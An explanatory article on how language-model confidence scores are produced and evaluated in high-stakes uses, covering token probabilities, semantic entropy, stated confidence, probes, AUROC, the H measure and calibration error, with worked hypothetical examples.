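# Calibration and uncertainty reporting for language models in high-stakes use: what AUROC and other measures show

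## What is a language model's confidence, and what can be asked of it?

A large language model answers a question by generating tokens, which are words or parts of words. The resulting text gives little sign of how reliable it is, because a correct drug dose and an invented one appear in the same fluent prose. Researchers have developed several ways to assign each answer a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should reflect how likely the answer is to be correct. This number is called the model's confidence, and the field that produces and tests such numbers is called uncertainty quantification.

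A language model's confidence score matters most where a wrong answer does serious damage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 80 models, opens with the New York lawyer who used ChatGPT for research and filed citations to cases that did not exist. If the score worked, a law firm, hospital or bank could accept answers with high scores and have a person check the rest. Whether a score works depends on what the organization needs from it, and researchers test several different properties under similar names.

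Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that definitions of uncertainty and confidence differ across the literature and that some papers use the two terms interchangeably. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 papers, distinguishes them. It defines uncertainty as the spread of a model's possible outputs, which has no right answer to check against, and confidence as a belief that one output is correct, which can be tested. Tao and colleagues define uncertainty as one minus confidence, so 0.8 confidence is 0.2 uncertainty. That convention is harmless if the score concerns one particular answer, which it usually does.

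### Where the number comes from

A language model might be asked how much of a drug is in a vial that holds 20 ml of a solution with 5 mg of the drug per ml. The correct answer is 100 mg, but a model that divides 20 by 5 instead of multiplying will answer 4 mg.

The earliest and most studied confidence scores come from token probabilities. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "100" a probability of 0.80 and then "mg" a probability of 0.95, the probability of that exact text is their product, 0.76. Products shrink as answers get longer, whatever their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n token probabilities. Here that is the square root of 0.76, about 0.87. In a related method, researchers send the answer back to the model, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability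 of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Confidence can be measured without access to token probabilities by sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many agree. The answers can differ between runs because the model draws its tokens at random. Suppose ten runs give "100 mg" four times, "0.1 g" three times, "one hundred milligrams" once and "4 mg" twice. Counting only identical strings gives the leading answer 4 of the 10. But the first three answers are the same dose, so grouping by meaning gives that dose 8 of the 10 and a confidence of 0.8.

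Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers are across the same groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities mix doubt about what to answer with doubt about how to phrase it, and that grouping by meaning removes the doubt about phrasing. Two answers go into the same group when a second model judges that each entails the other. The version in *HalluScan* (2026) computes H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For the vial, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and natural logarithms, H is 0.50. Treating every phrasing as a separate answer would give 1.28. If all ten samples agreed, H would be zero.

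Semantic entropy has two limits. First, it is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.50 whether the user sees 100 mg or 4 mg. Tao and colleagues wanted a score for each answer, and they left semantic entropy out for this reason and because of the extra computation needed for repeated sampling. Second, the entropy is zero when the model repeats the same error every time. Liang and colleagues found this with a small Qwen model, whose sampled answers to a maths question all agreed on a wrong result. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) limit the method to what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect outputs and only a subset of the false things models write.

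A user can also ask the model to state its confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt that requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and the model might reply "100 mg, 0.95". If the model expresses its confidence in words ("it is probably 100 mg"), a second model converts them into a number. Stated confidence is attractive because it works with any model that a user can reach through a chat window. But sometimes the reply contains no number that a program can extract, a failure that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts separately from a badly chosen number. When there is a number, it tends to be one of a few that recur across replies. As a remedy, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes combining the stated confidence with the token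 probabilities of the digits the model could have written.

The last source is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing its output. To build one, a researcher collects activations for thousands of answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the mark. For a new answer such as "100 mg", it might return 0.85. *ShED-HD* (2025) distinguishes these accuracy probes from semantic entropy probes, which are trained to predict whether semantic entropy is high. An entropy probe approximates semantic entropy from a single run, which takes less compute than repeated sampling. Both types need access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not offer.

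### Which of these numbers are probabilities?

A confidence score of 0.87 from a geometric mean looks the same as 0.87 from any other source. But a number is a probability only if it is the probability of some event, and that event differs between sources.

| Score | Vial example | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.76 | Probability that the model writes exactly "100 mg" |
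| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.87 | A score; no event has this probability |
| True/False check | 0.90 | Probability of "True" rather than "False" in reply to a second prompt |
| Share of samples with the same meaning | 0.80 | Estimated probability that another sample means 100 mg |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | A score for the question, with no fixed upper limit of 1 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | A score in the form of a probability |
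| Accuracy probe | 0.85 | Estimated probability of a correct answer, for questions like those in the training set |

Rescaling an entropy score to lie between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by the largest value it could take, which for ten samples turns 0.50 into 0.22.

Most of the genuine probabilities here measure how likely the model is to write something, but someone at a patient's bedside wants to know whether it is true. For sampled answers, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) explain in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it only if the model's spread of answers matches its beliefs. They call this assumption sampling faithfulness, and the literature usually leaves it unstated. The model's beliefs would also have to match the facts for that share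 to show how likely the answer is to be true.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, the share of samples that give an answer closely matches how often such answers are correct. The result applies to sampling and may not hold for other kinds of confidence.

Matta and colleagues report a less reassuring result for a Qwen model trained to reason. They used two-step questions that can't be answered correctly without getting the second step right. The model's confidence in the whole question should therefore never exceed its confidence in the second step alone when the first is already solved. When confidence was measured by the share of samples, confidence in the whole question was higher on 31% of questions. Sixteen samples per question give only a rough estimate, so chance must account for some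 of these reversals, but the researchers describe many of the differences as substantial.

Stated confidence does worse on an even simpler requirement, that the probabilities of rival answers add up to one when a question has one correct answer. Matta and colleagues took 1,500 short factual questions, drew sixteen answers to each, and added up the confidence across answers with different meanings. The sum differed from one by an average of 5.06 for stated confidence and 4.13 for the True/False check. The model had rated each rival answer as nearly certain. Shares of samples add up to one by construction, so they cannot fail this test. The sums depend partly on the model that grouped the answers, since splitting one answer across two groups inflates them, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also reports overconfidence, with mean stated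 confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. One of the models tested there, Gemma-3-4B, got only 16% of the questions right, which left a lot of room for overconfidence.

A less obvious problem with token probabilities is that the same answer gets different ones depending on the text before it. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, averaged over five models and four sets of questions, was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Anyone who reports an answer's token probability therefore has to report the preceding text as well.

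### Labels, thresholds and coverage

Testing any of these scores requires a correctness label, which marks each answer as right or wrong. A person, another language model, or a program that matches the answer against a reference can assign the label. The method can change the label. For example, exact matching against "100 mg" would mark the equivalent "0.1 g" wrong. Liang and colleagues observe that papers often leave their labeling rule implicit and then compare results across different rules. Kim and Kang add that the score and the label must refer to the same answer, which rules out computing the score for the reference answer instead of the one the model gave.

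When a language model is in use, there are no labels to show which answers are correct, so systems usually apply a threshold to the model's confidence. They use answers with confidence above the threshold and withhold the rest or send them to a person. This is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 150 of 200 questions and gets 6 of the 150 wrong, its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 4%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers selective risk.

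A threshold can only separate cases whose scores differ, so when many cases share a score, more of them may have to be rejected to reach a given accuracy. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that reaching at least 98% accuracy on the accepted cases meant rejecting 39.7% of all cases with ordinary stated confidence, but 28.1% with the finer scores from digit probabilities.

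### Ranking, calibration and decisions

A confidence score discriminates well if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are correct, so that about 90% of the answers with confidence 0.9 are right. A score can have one property without the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of a respondent who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, but the 99% is badly misleading. Conversely, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every answer is calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

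A score can rank answers well and still lead to bad decisions if the threshold for acting on it is wrong. Suppose a clinic reviews every answer scored below 0.9, and its model, like the respondent described earlier, gives 1.00 to its right answers and 0.99 to its wrong ones. The clinic will review nothing and miss every error, although a threshold of 0.995 would have caught them all. Its mistake was to take the scores at face value when setting the threshold. The right threshold also depends on the harm of a wrong answer compared with the burden of an unnecessary review, which the score does not measure.

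Published evaluations mostly use ranking measures. Of the 159 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of measure varies with the type of method. In its table of methods, most of those that compare sampled answers are evaluated only on ranking, while several that treat the model's weights as uncertain are evaluated only on calibration. A hospital choosing between the two types would often find no measure reported for both in the original papers.

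### Two quantities called AUROC

The most common ranking measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly drawn item of one kind has a higher score than a randomly drawn item of another kind, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. What an AUROC means depends on what the two kinds are, and papers use the term for two different choices.

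Error-detection AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Outcome AUROC measures how well the model's scores separate two groups of cases, such as patients who needed emergency care and patients who did not. Suppose a model gives one patient a 0.97 probability of needing emergency care and another patient 0.04, and only the first needed it. For outcome AUROC, these scores are far apart, as they should be. But if the model turns them into the answers "yes" and "no", both answers are correct, and its confidence in them is 0.97 and 0.96. Error-detection AUROC compares the confidence of correct answers like these with that of the model's wrong answers.

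Psychologists who study human confidence have long distinguished Type 1 from Type 2 measures. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) computes both from a single set of ratings. The models labelled items as imagined or perceived and rated their confidence in each label. Type 1 AUC gives the ratings a plus sign for "imagined" and a minus sign for "perceived", and measures how well they separate imagined items from perceived ones. Type 2 AUC drops the signs and measures error detection, or how well the ratings separate correct labels from incorrect ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) calls this second measure Type-2 AUROC, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) call it AUROC2, and many other papers just call it AUROC.

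The confusion is easiest to make in medicine. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities had an error-detection AUROC of 0.87 on about 2,500 US medical exam questions. A hurried reader could mistake this for a measure of diagnostic skill. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70. Across the models in the study, AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities.

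Those results don't settle which source of confidence ranks answers better. Tao and colleagues found that hedging words outperformed both token probabilities and stated numbers on a broad exam-style test, but part of that lead came from how replies were scored. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judging model scored those replies as highly uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so AUROC rose even though the models' hedges were no more informative. Kim and Kang show that the order can easily reverse. With the same answers and labels, the error-detection AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.702, while that of token probability was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt.

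### Two systems with the same answers

This invented example compares the measures on equal terms. Systems A and B give the same answers to 1,000 questions, 900 of them correct and 100 wrong. They differ only in the confidence they report. The answers fall into four groups, from most to least confident, and each system reports a single confidence value for all the answers in a group.

| Answers in group | Wrong answers | Confidence from System A | Confidence from System B |
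|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 35 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The bottom row covers 50 answers, 35 of which are wrong. For these answers, System A shows users a confidence of 0.30, while System B shows 0.96.

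## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

Systems A and B report different confidence values but rank the four groups of answers in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it is the same for both systems, however differently they behave in use.

### From a threshold to a curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct answers released against the share of wrong answers released as the threshold moves. If the threshold is so high that no answer reaches it, the organization releases nothing and a person reviews everything. Lowering it to admit the top group releases 495 of the 900 correct answers and 5 of the 100 wrong ones. Each further step admits another group.

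| Groups released | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Top group | 495 (55.0%) | 5 (5%) |
| Top two | 780 (86.7%) | 20 (20%) |
| Top three | 885 (98.3%) | 65 (65%) |
| All four | 900 (100%) | 100 (100%) |

The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers released (the true positive rate) on the vertical axis against the share of wrong answers released (the false positive rate) on the horizontal axis, with straight lines between the points. Medical papers call the true positive rate sensitivity and usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

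Guessing would give a curve along the diagonal, with an area of 0.5 under it, while a perfect ranking would give one that runs up the left edge and along the top, with an area of 1. For Systems A and B, the area consists of four trapezoids, one for each group, with areas of 0.014, 0.106, 0.416 and 0.347, which add up to 0.883.

The pairwise definition of AUROC gives the same number. With c₁ for the confidence of a random correct answer and c₀ for that of a random wrong one, it is

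AUROC = P(c₁ > c₀) + ½ P(c₁ = c₀)

With 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, there are 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 73,500 of them, the two tie in 12,000, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4,500. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 79,500 out of 90,000, which is 0.883 again.

Going through every pair is slow for a large test set, so programs usually sort the answers by confidence and add up their ranks. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, use this shortcut in their work on errors made by medical models. Number the answers from least to most confident, give tied answers their average rank, and let R be the sum of the ranks of the n₁ correct answers. With n₀ wrong answers,

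AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀)

For Systems A and B, R is 484,950. Subtracting 405,450, the smallest sum that 900 ranks can have, gives 79,500, as before. Anyone using the formula has to check whether a higher score means more confidence or less, because entering uncertainty as if it were confidence reverses every pair and turns an AUROC of 0.883 into 0.117.

### Why the confidence values still matter

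Suppose a hospital releases without review any answer with a confidence of 0.95 or above. With System A, it releases the top two groups, which contain 800 answers, and 20 of them (2.5%) are wrong. With System B, even the least confident answers have a score of 0.96, so the hospital releases all 1,000 answers, and 100 of them (10%) are wrong. The hospital releases five times as many errors with System B, even though the two systems have the same AUROC.

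The hospital could check a large sample of System B's answers and find that those scored 0.98 are right 95% of the time, those scored 0.97 are right 70% of the time and those scored 0.96 are right 30% of the time. Replacing each score with the measured accuracy would make System B's scores match System A's. This simple form of recalibration keeps the groups in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.883.

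Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) defend AUROC on these grounds in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. In function calling, a language model writes a command that other software carries out, such as transferring money or deleting data, so some mistakes are irreversible. They gave eight open models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, requests from a public benchmark and used a program to match each command against a reference. They tested how well several confidence scores separated correct commands from incorrect ones. Across four kinds of task combined, the average error-detection AUROC was 0.76 for the product of token probabilities, 0.72 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for a True/False check.

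AUROC makes this comparison possible because it measures whether correct commands tend to have lower entropy than incorrect ones. Entropy is not a probability, so an entropy of 0.5 can't be checked against an accuracy of 50%. The scores that could be read as probabilities ranked differently on calibration than on AUROC. The probability of the least likely token in the command was better calibrated than the product of all the token probabilities, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.72.

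Ye and colleagues argue that discrimination should come first when a system can decline to act, because recalibration can correct the values later. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. If the curve always rises, the answers stay in the same order and AUROC does not change. Recalibration then affects where the threshold should go, but not which score is preferable.

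The researchers note exceptions to this argument. Isotonic regression fits a step function, so answers on the same step become tied. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin, which can put a higher-scoring bin below a lower-scoring one. The True/False check needed this kind of reordering, which a curve that always rises cannot provide. Its accuracy was about 75% near a confidence of 0.2, 63% near 0.5 and 90% near 0.8, and then declined at higher confidence.

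This is a good defence of AUROC for a researcher choosing between scores. But a hospital that installs System B can't recalibrate it without labelled answers to the kinds of questions its staff ask. Until someone collects those answers, the 0.95 rule will keep releasing all 100 errors.

### A high AUROC with an unusable threshold

In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of a misplaced threshold in MedGemma-27B, a model that reads medical images and text. They showed it chest X-rays and asked whether each supported a statement, such as that there was no abnormal finding. Their score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A model that writes the more likely of the two words is applying a threshold of 0.5 to this score.

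The test set contained 668 X-rays, labelled by a majority vote of five radiologists. The outcome AUROC for the "No Finding" label was 0.921, which means that a randomly drawn normal X-ray had a higher "No Finding" score than a randomly drawn abnormal one about 92% of the time. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the model classified every X-ray as abnormal, because even the normal X-rays all scored below 0.5.

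The researchers used a separate set of images to find a better threshold, 0.005. At that threshold, the model recognized 94.5% of the normal X-rays but also called about 30% of the abnormal ones normal (a specificity of 0.696). They had picked the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives no extra weight to missed disease. A hospital that wanted to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist would need a much stricter threshold and would clear fewer of them, but it couldn't work out how many from the AUROC of 0.921.

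The default threshold was too high for some findings and too low for others. For implanted or attached devices such as tubes, it caught 99.4% of the X-rays that showed one but correctly cleared only 10.8% of those that didn't, and the better threshold was 0.899. For 11 of the 13 findings, the better threshold was below 0.5. The exact thresholds are uncertain because only 234 X-rays were available for choosing them, but 0.005 and 0.899 are too far apart for any single threshold to suit both findings.

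AUROC was still useful here because it showed whether the threshold was misplaced or the model could not do the task. On a set of eye images labelled for glaucoma, MedGemma-27B had an AUROC of 0.494, which is no better than guessing, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

### When errors are rare

The error rate doesn't directly affect AUROC. One axis of the ROC curve is a share of the correct answers and the other is a share of the wrong answers, so neither depends on how many of each there are. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing test sets with different error rates, but it also means that AUROC doesn't show how common errors are, which matters a lot to reviewers.

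Suppose a hospital reviews the 200 answers in System A's two lowest groups and finds that 80 of them, or 40%, are wrong. A second hospital asks easier questions, and only 10 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, but it has the same ROC curve and therefore the same AUROC, 0.883. The same review policy flags 8 of the 10 wrong answers (80%) and 132 of the 990 correct ones (13.3%). Only 8 of the 140 flagged answers, or about 6%, are wrong.

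The function-calling results show the same effect among the answers that a system releases. Ye and colleagues refined the product of token probabilities by counting only tokens that affect what the command does, such as the function name and the values passed to it. This score had an average AUROC of 0.78 both on the simplest tasks and on harder tasks that required several commands and a choice between functions. Declining the 30% of commands with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest tasks and from 79% to 86% on the harder ones. The error rate among the remaining commands was therefore 4% on the simplest tasks and 14% on the harder ones, even though the AUROC and the share declined were the same.

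Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the error rate. When the aim is to find wrong answers, recall is the share of wrong answers that the review catches, and precision is the share of reviewed answers that are wrong. Averaging precision over the steps in recall gives an AUPRC of 0.46 for the first hospital and 0.09 for the second, whereas random guessing would give 0.10 and 0.01.

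AUPRC is therefore closer to what reviewers experience, but it is hard to interpret without the error rate and unsuitable for comparing test sets with different error rates. It also depends on whether the target is wrong answers or correct ones. With correct answers as the target, the first hospital's AUPRC is 0.98, but guessing would already give 0.90.

### Averaging over thresholds that nobody would use

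Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that AUROC is also the average height of the ROC curve. In the example, it is the average share of correct answers released if every share of wrong answers released, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. Few organizations would consider that whole range. If a hospital will never accept a threshold that releases more than 20% of the wrong answers, only the left fifth of the curve matters to it. That part contributes 0.120 of the total area of 0.883, and the other 86% of the area comes from thresholds the hospital has ruled out.

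Comparing systems by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice when their ROC curves cross. For example, a hypothetical System C could give the same 1,000 answers but rank them differently.

| Group in System C | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 405 | 5 |
| Second | 333 | 15 |
| Third | 162 | 10 |
| Least confident | 0 | 70 |

System C's AUROC of 0.898 is slightly higher than System A's, but a hospital that can tolerate 20 released errors would get 780 correct answers with System A and only 738 with System C. System C's higher AUROC comes from the lower part of its ranking, where it puts 70 wrong answers below every correct one. A hospital that can tolerate 30 errors could therefore release all 900 correct answers with System C, but not with System A.

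Crossing curves are common in practice. Hand explains that researchers usually compare systems with similar performance, whose curves are likely to cross. He cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten data sets, where only one data set had a classifier that was best across the whole curve.

Partial AUROC addresses this by measuring the area over a restricted range. Up to the hospital's limit of 20%, the average height of the curve is 0.60 for System A and 0.53 for System C, while guessing would give 0.10. This reverses the order of the two systems, which is the right result for this hospital. But someone must choose the limit, and partial AUROCs with different limits are not comparable.

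Similar reversals occur with real confidence scores. Ye and colleagues compared the product of token probabilities (AUROC 0.76) with a version of semantic entropy that groups equivalent commands (AUROC 0.74). When the system declined 30% of the commands, semantic entropy did slightly better on a measure of the benefit from declining. At 50%, the product did slightly better. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

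### Hand's objection and the reply

Hand considers crossing curves a well-known weakness of AUROC and argues that it has a more serious one, which concerns how bad different mistakes are. In the hospital example, the two mistakes are releasing a wrong answer and reviewing a correct one. How many times worse one is than the other determines the best threshold. If releasing a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as reviewing a correct one, releasing a group of answers is better than reviewing it only if the group has more than 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

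Often nobody knows the ratio in advance. One solution is to find the lowest possible loss at each plausible ratio, then average these losses, giving more weight to the likelier ratios. Hand proved that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind, except that the system's own scores determine the weights. The next table applies his result to Systems A and C. Each group's weight is its share of the answers, and the ratio next to it is the one at which releasing the group and reviewing it lead to the same loss.

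| Group | System A: weight | System A: cost ratio | System C: weight | System C: cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 50% | 99 to 1 | 41% | 81 to 1 |
| Second | 30% | 19 to 1 | 35% | 22 to 1 |
| Third | 15% | 2.3 to 1 | 17% | 16 to 1 |
| Least confident | 5% | 0.4 to 1 | 7% | 0 to 1 |

For System A, AUROC gives half the weight to a hospital that considers a released error 99 times as bad as an unnecessary review. For System C, it gives no weight to such a hospital and 7% to one that considers released errors harmless. But the harm from a wrong drug dose depends on the patient and the drug, not on the hospital's software. Hand calls AUROC "fundamentally incoherent" for this reason, and compares it to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

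Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every system, but someone still has to choose that distribution. Hand suggested reporting one result with a distribution chosen for the problem and another with a standard one centred on equal costs. After hearing from researchers whose classes were very unequal in size, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, replaced that standard with one that puts more weight on mistakes about the rarer class. Their example is card fraud, where questioning a legitimate payment may take a phone call and missing a fraudulent one may cost thousands of dollars.

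Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, trace the problem to Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, since many users have never seen a ROC curve and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on another. They instead suppose that a user picks an answer at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If every balance between the two kinds of mistake is equally likely, after allowing for how common correct and wrong answers are, then

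expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

The same formula applies to every system, so the incoherence disappears, but only if users set thresholds without regard to costs. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25 under this formula, because many of the randomly chosen thresholds are bad. A hospital that sets its threshold carefully is closer to Hand's assumption.

Hand later accepted that AUROC can be coherent when staff can investigate only a fixed share of cases. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve ...*, consider screening programmes and fraud teams with this limit. A hospital that can review 200 of every 1,000 answers will review the 200 with the lowest confidence, whatever their scores are. The weight given to each possible share then no longer depends on the system's scores. But AUROC still treats every share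 from none to all as equally likely, an assumption Hand and Anagnostopoulos think is seldom if ever appropriate.

The dispute does not affect the pairwise meaning of AUROC. Flach and colleagues say that this meaning does not depend on the model, and Hand calls it a natural interpretation. But he rejects using AUROC to decide which system will do less damage. Systems A and C show why that would be a mistake. If a released error is as bad as 19 unnecessary reviews, the lowest possible loss is equivalent to 500 reviews with System A and 542 with System C. If it is as bad as 10, the losses are 320 and 300. Which system is better depends on how bad a released error is relative to an unnecessary review, so it cannot be determined by comparing their AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.898.

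### Mixing easy and hard questions

A model's AUROC can be high because its confidence is higher on easy topics than on hard ones, even if its confidence can't identify the errors within any topic. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about drug names and gets 90% right, and does 1,000 dose calculations and gets 50% right. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for every drug name and 0.5 for every calculation. Within each topic, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, but for the combined test set it is 0.74. A pharmacist who uses the model only for dose calculations couldn't tell from its confidence score which answers are more likely to be wrong.

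*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) separates pairs within groups from pairs between groups to make such effects visible. In the drug example, 500,000 of the 840,000 pairs compare a name with a calculation, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 90% of them. The other 340,000 are all ties.

Pooling can also lower AUROC if a score ranks answers well within each topic but its values fall in a different range for each. Ye and colleagues pooled their four kinds of task to account for this, since a system in use would normally have one threshold for all of them. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76 on the separate tasks and 0.71 on the pooled tasks.

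Command length, which the researchers had included as a deliberately poor score, shifted in the opposite direction. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.58 on the separate tasks but 0.61 on the combination, probably because the harder tasks needed longer commands, so length helped to identify the task. Both shifts are small compared with the sampling error for a single model, though they are in the expected directions.

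### Comparing models that make different mistakes

Error-detection AUROC depends on which answers a model gets wrong, and two models rarely make the same errors. Vankadaru and colleagues trained probes to predict whether four models would give false answers to medical questions. Probe AUROC was 0.863 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave false answers 20.8% of the time, and 0.767 for PMC-LLaMA-7B, which gave them 57.3% of the time. The difference might mean Llama-3.1's activations contain a clearer sign of error, or just that its errors were easier to spot.

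A more accurate model can have a lower AUROC. Suppose a new version of System A correctly answers the 35 questions in its lowest-confidence group that it used to get wrong, and gives each of these answers a confidence of 0.99. Nothing else changes. The system now makes 65 errors instead of 100, but its AUROC falls from 0.883 to 0.830. This happens because the errors it stopped making were the easiest to detect, while the remaining errors are mixed in with answers given with higher confidence.

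Test procedures can make this problem worse. Ye and colleagues included 240 requests that the available functions could not satisfy, so the correct response was to issue no command. Because a refusal contains no command to score, they kept only the requests for which a model issued one anyway. That left 37 requests for one Qwen model and 215 for another, so the two models' AUROCs come from very different sets of mistakes. Comparing several scores on the same model's answers avoids this problem because every score is tested on the same errors.

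### How many errors does the test need?

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller class, which in most tests of a good model is the wrong answers. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in 1982. With A for the AUROC, n₀ wrong answers and n₁ correct ones, and wrong answers as the class to detect, the formula is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₀n₁)

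where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.883 with 100 wrong answers out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.022, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.04. With only 10 wrong answers out of 1,000, the margin is about ±0.14. The true AUROC could then be anywhere from a mediocre 0.75 to nearly perfect. The formula makes assumptions about the shape of the score distributions, so these margins are approximate.

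This is a problem for high-stakes uses, where a model should make few errors. At an error rate of 1%, a test needs about 10,000 labelled answers to contain 100 wrong ones.

The function-calling tests had margins of a similar size. Ye and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test set at random many times and recalculating the AUROC each time. On a task with 200 requests and an accuracy of about 90%, the typical standard error for one model was 0.065, or a 95% margin of about ±0.13. With 1,000 requests from all four tasks, it was 0.025, or about ±0.05. Many of the differences between scores are smaller than this. Testing the scores on the same answers makes the differences less uncertain, because some of the random variation affects all the scores equally. Even so, a paired test across the eight models found no systematic advantage for the refined version of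 the token-probability score, which had raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78.

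## How is calibration measured, and when does a good score mislead?

Systems A and B both have an AUROC of 0.883, but System B reports a confidence of 0.96 for answers that are right only 30% of the time. Calibration measures can detect this mismatch because they compare confidence with observed accuracy. However, a system can get a perfect score on some of these measures even if its confidence values don't help identify any of its errors.

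### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram shows accuracy at each level of confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and draws a bar for each bin to show the share of its answers that are correct. If the system is calibrated, the bars reach the diagonal line where accuracy equals confidence. A bar that stops short of the line shows overconfidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes two common ways to choose the bins, giving them either equal width or equal numbers of answers.

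System A's four groups all lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. System B's groups all have confidence between 0.96 and 0.99, but their accuracy ranges from 30% to 99%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

With one bin for each confidence value, System A has an ECE of 0. System B's gaps are 0, 0.03, 0.27 and 0.66, and weighting them by group size gives an ECE of 0.0825. System B's confidence is off by about 8 percentage points on average, but the gap is zero for half of the answers and 66 points for the 50 answers that a hospital would most want to catch. Averaging within bins also hides extreme cases. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a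 single wildly incorrect prediction may barely affect ECE.

Suppose System D gives the same 1,000 answers and reports a confidence of 0.90 for each. Since 900 of the answers are right, its ECE is 0, the same as System A's and better than System B's, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

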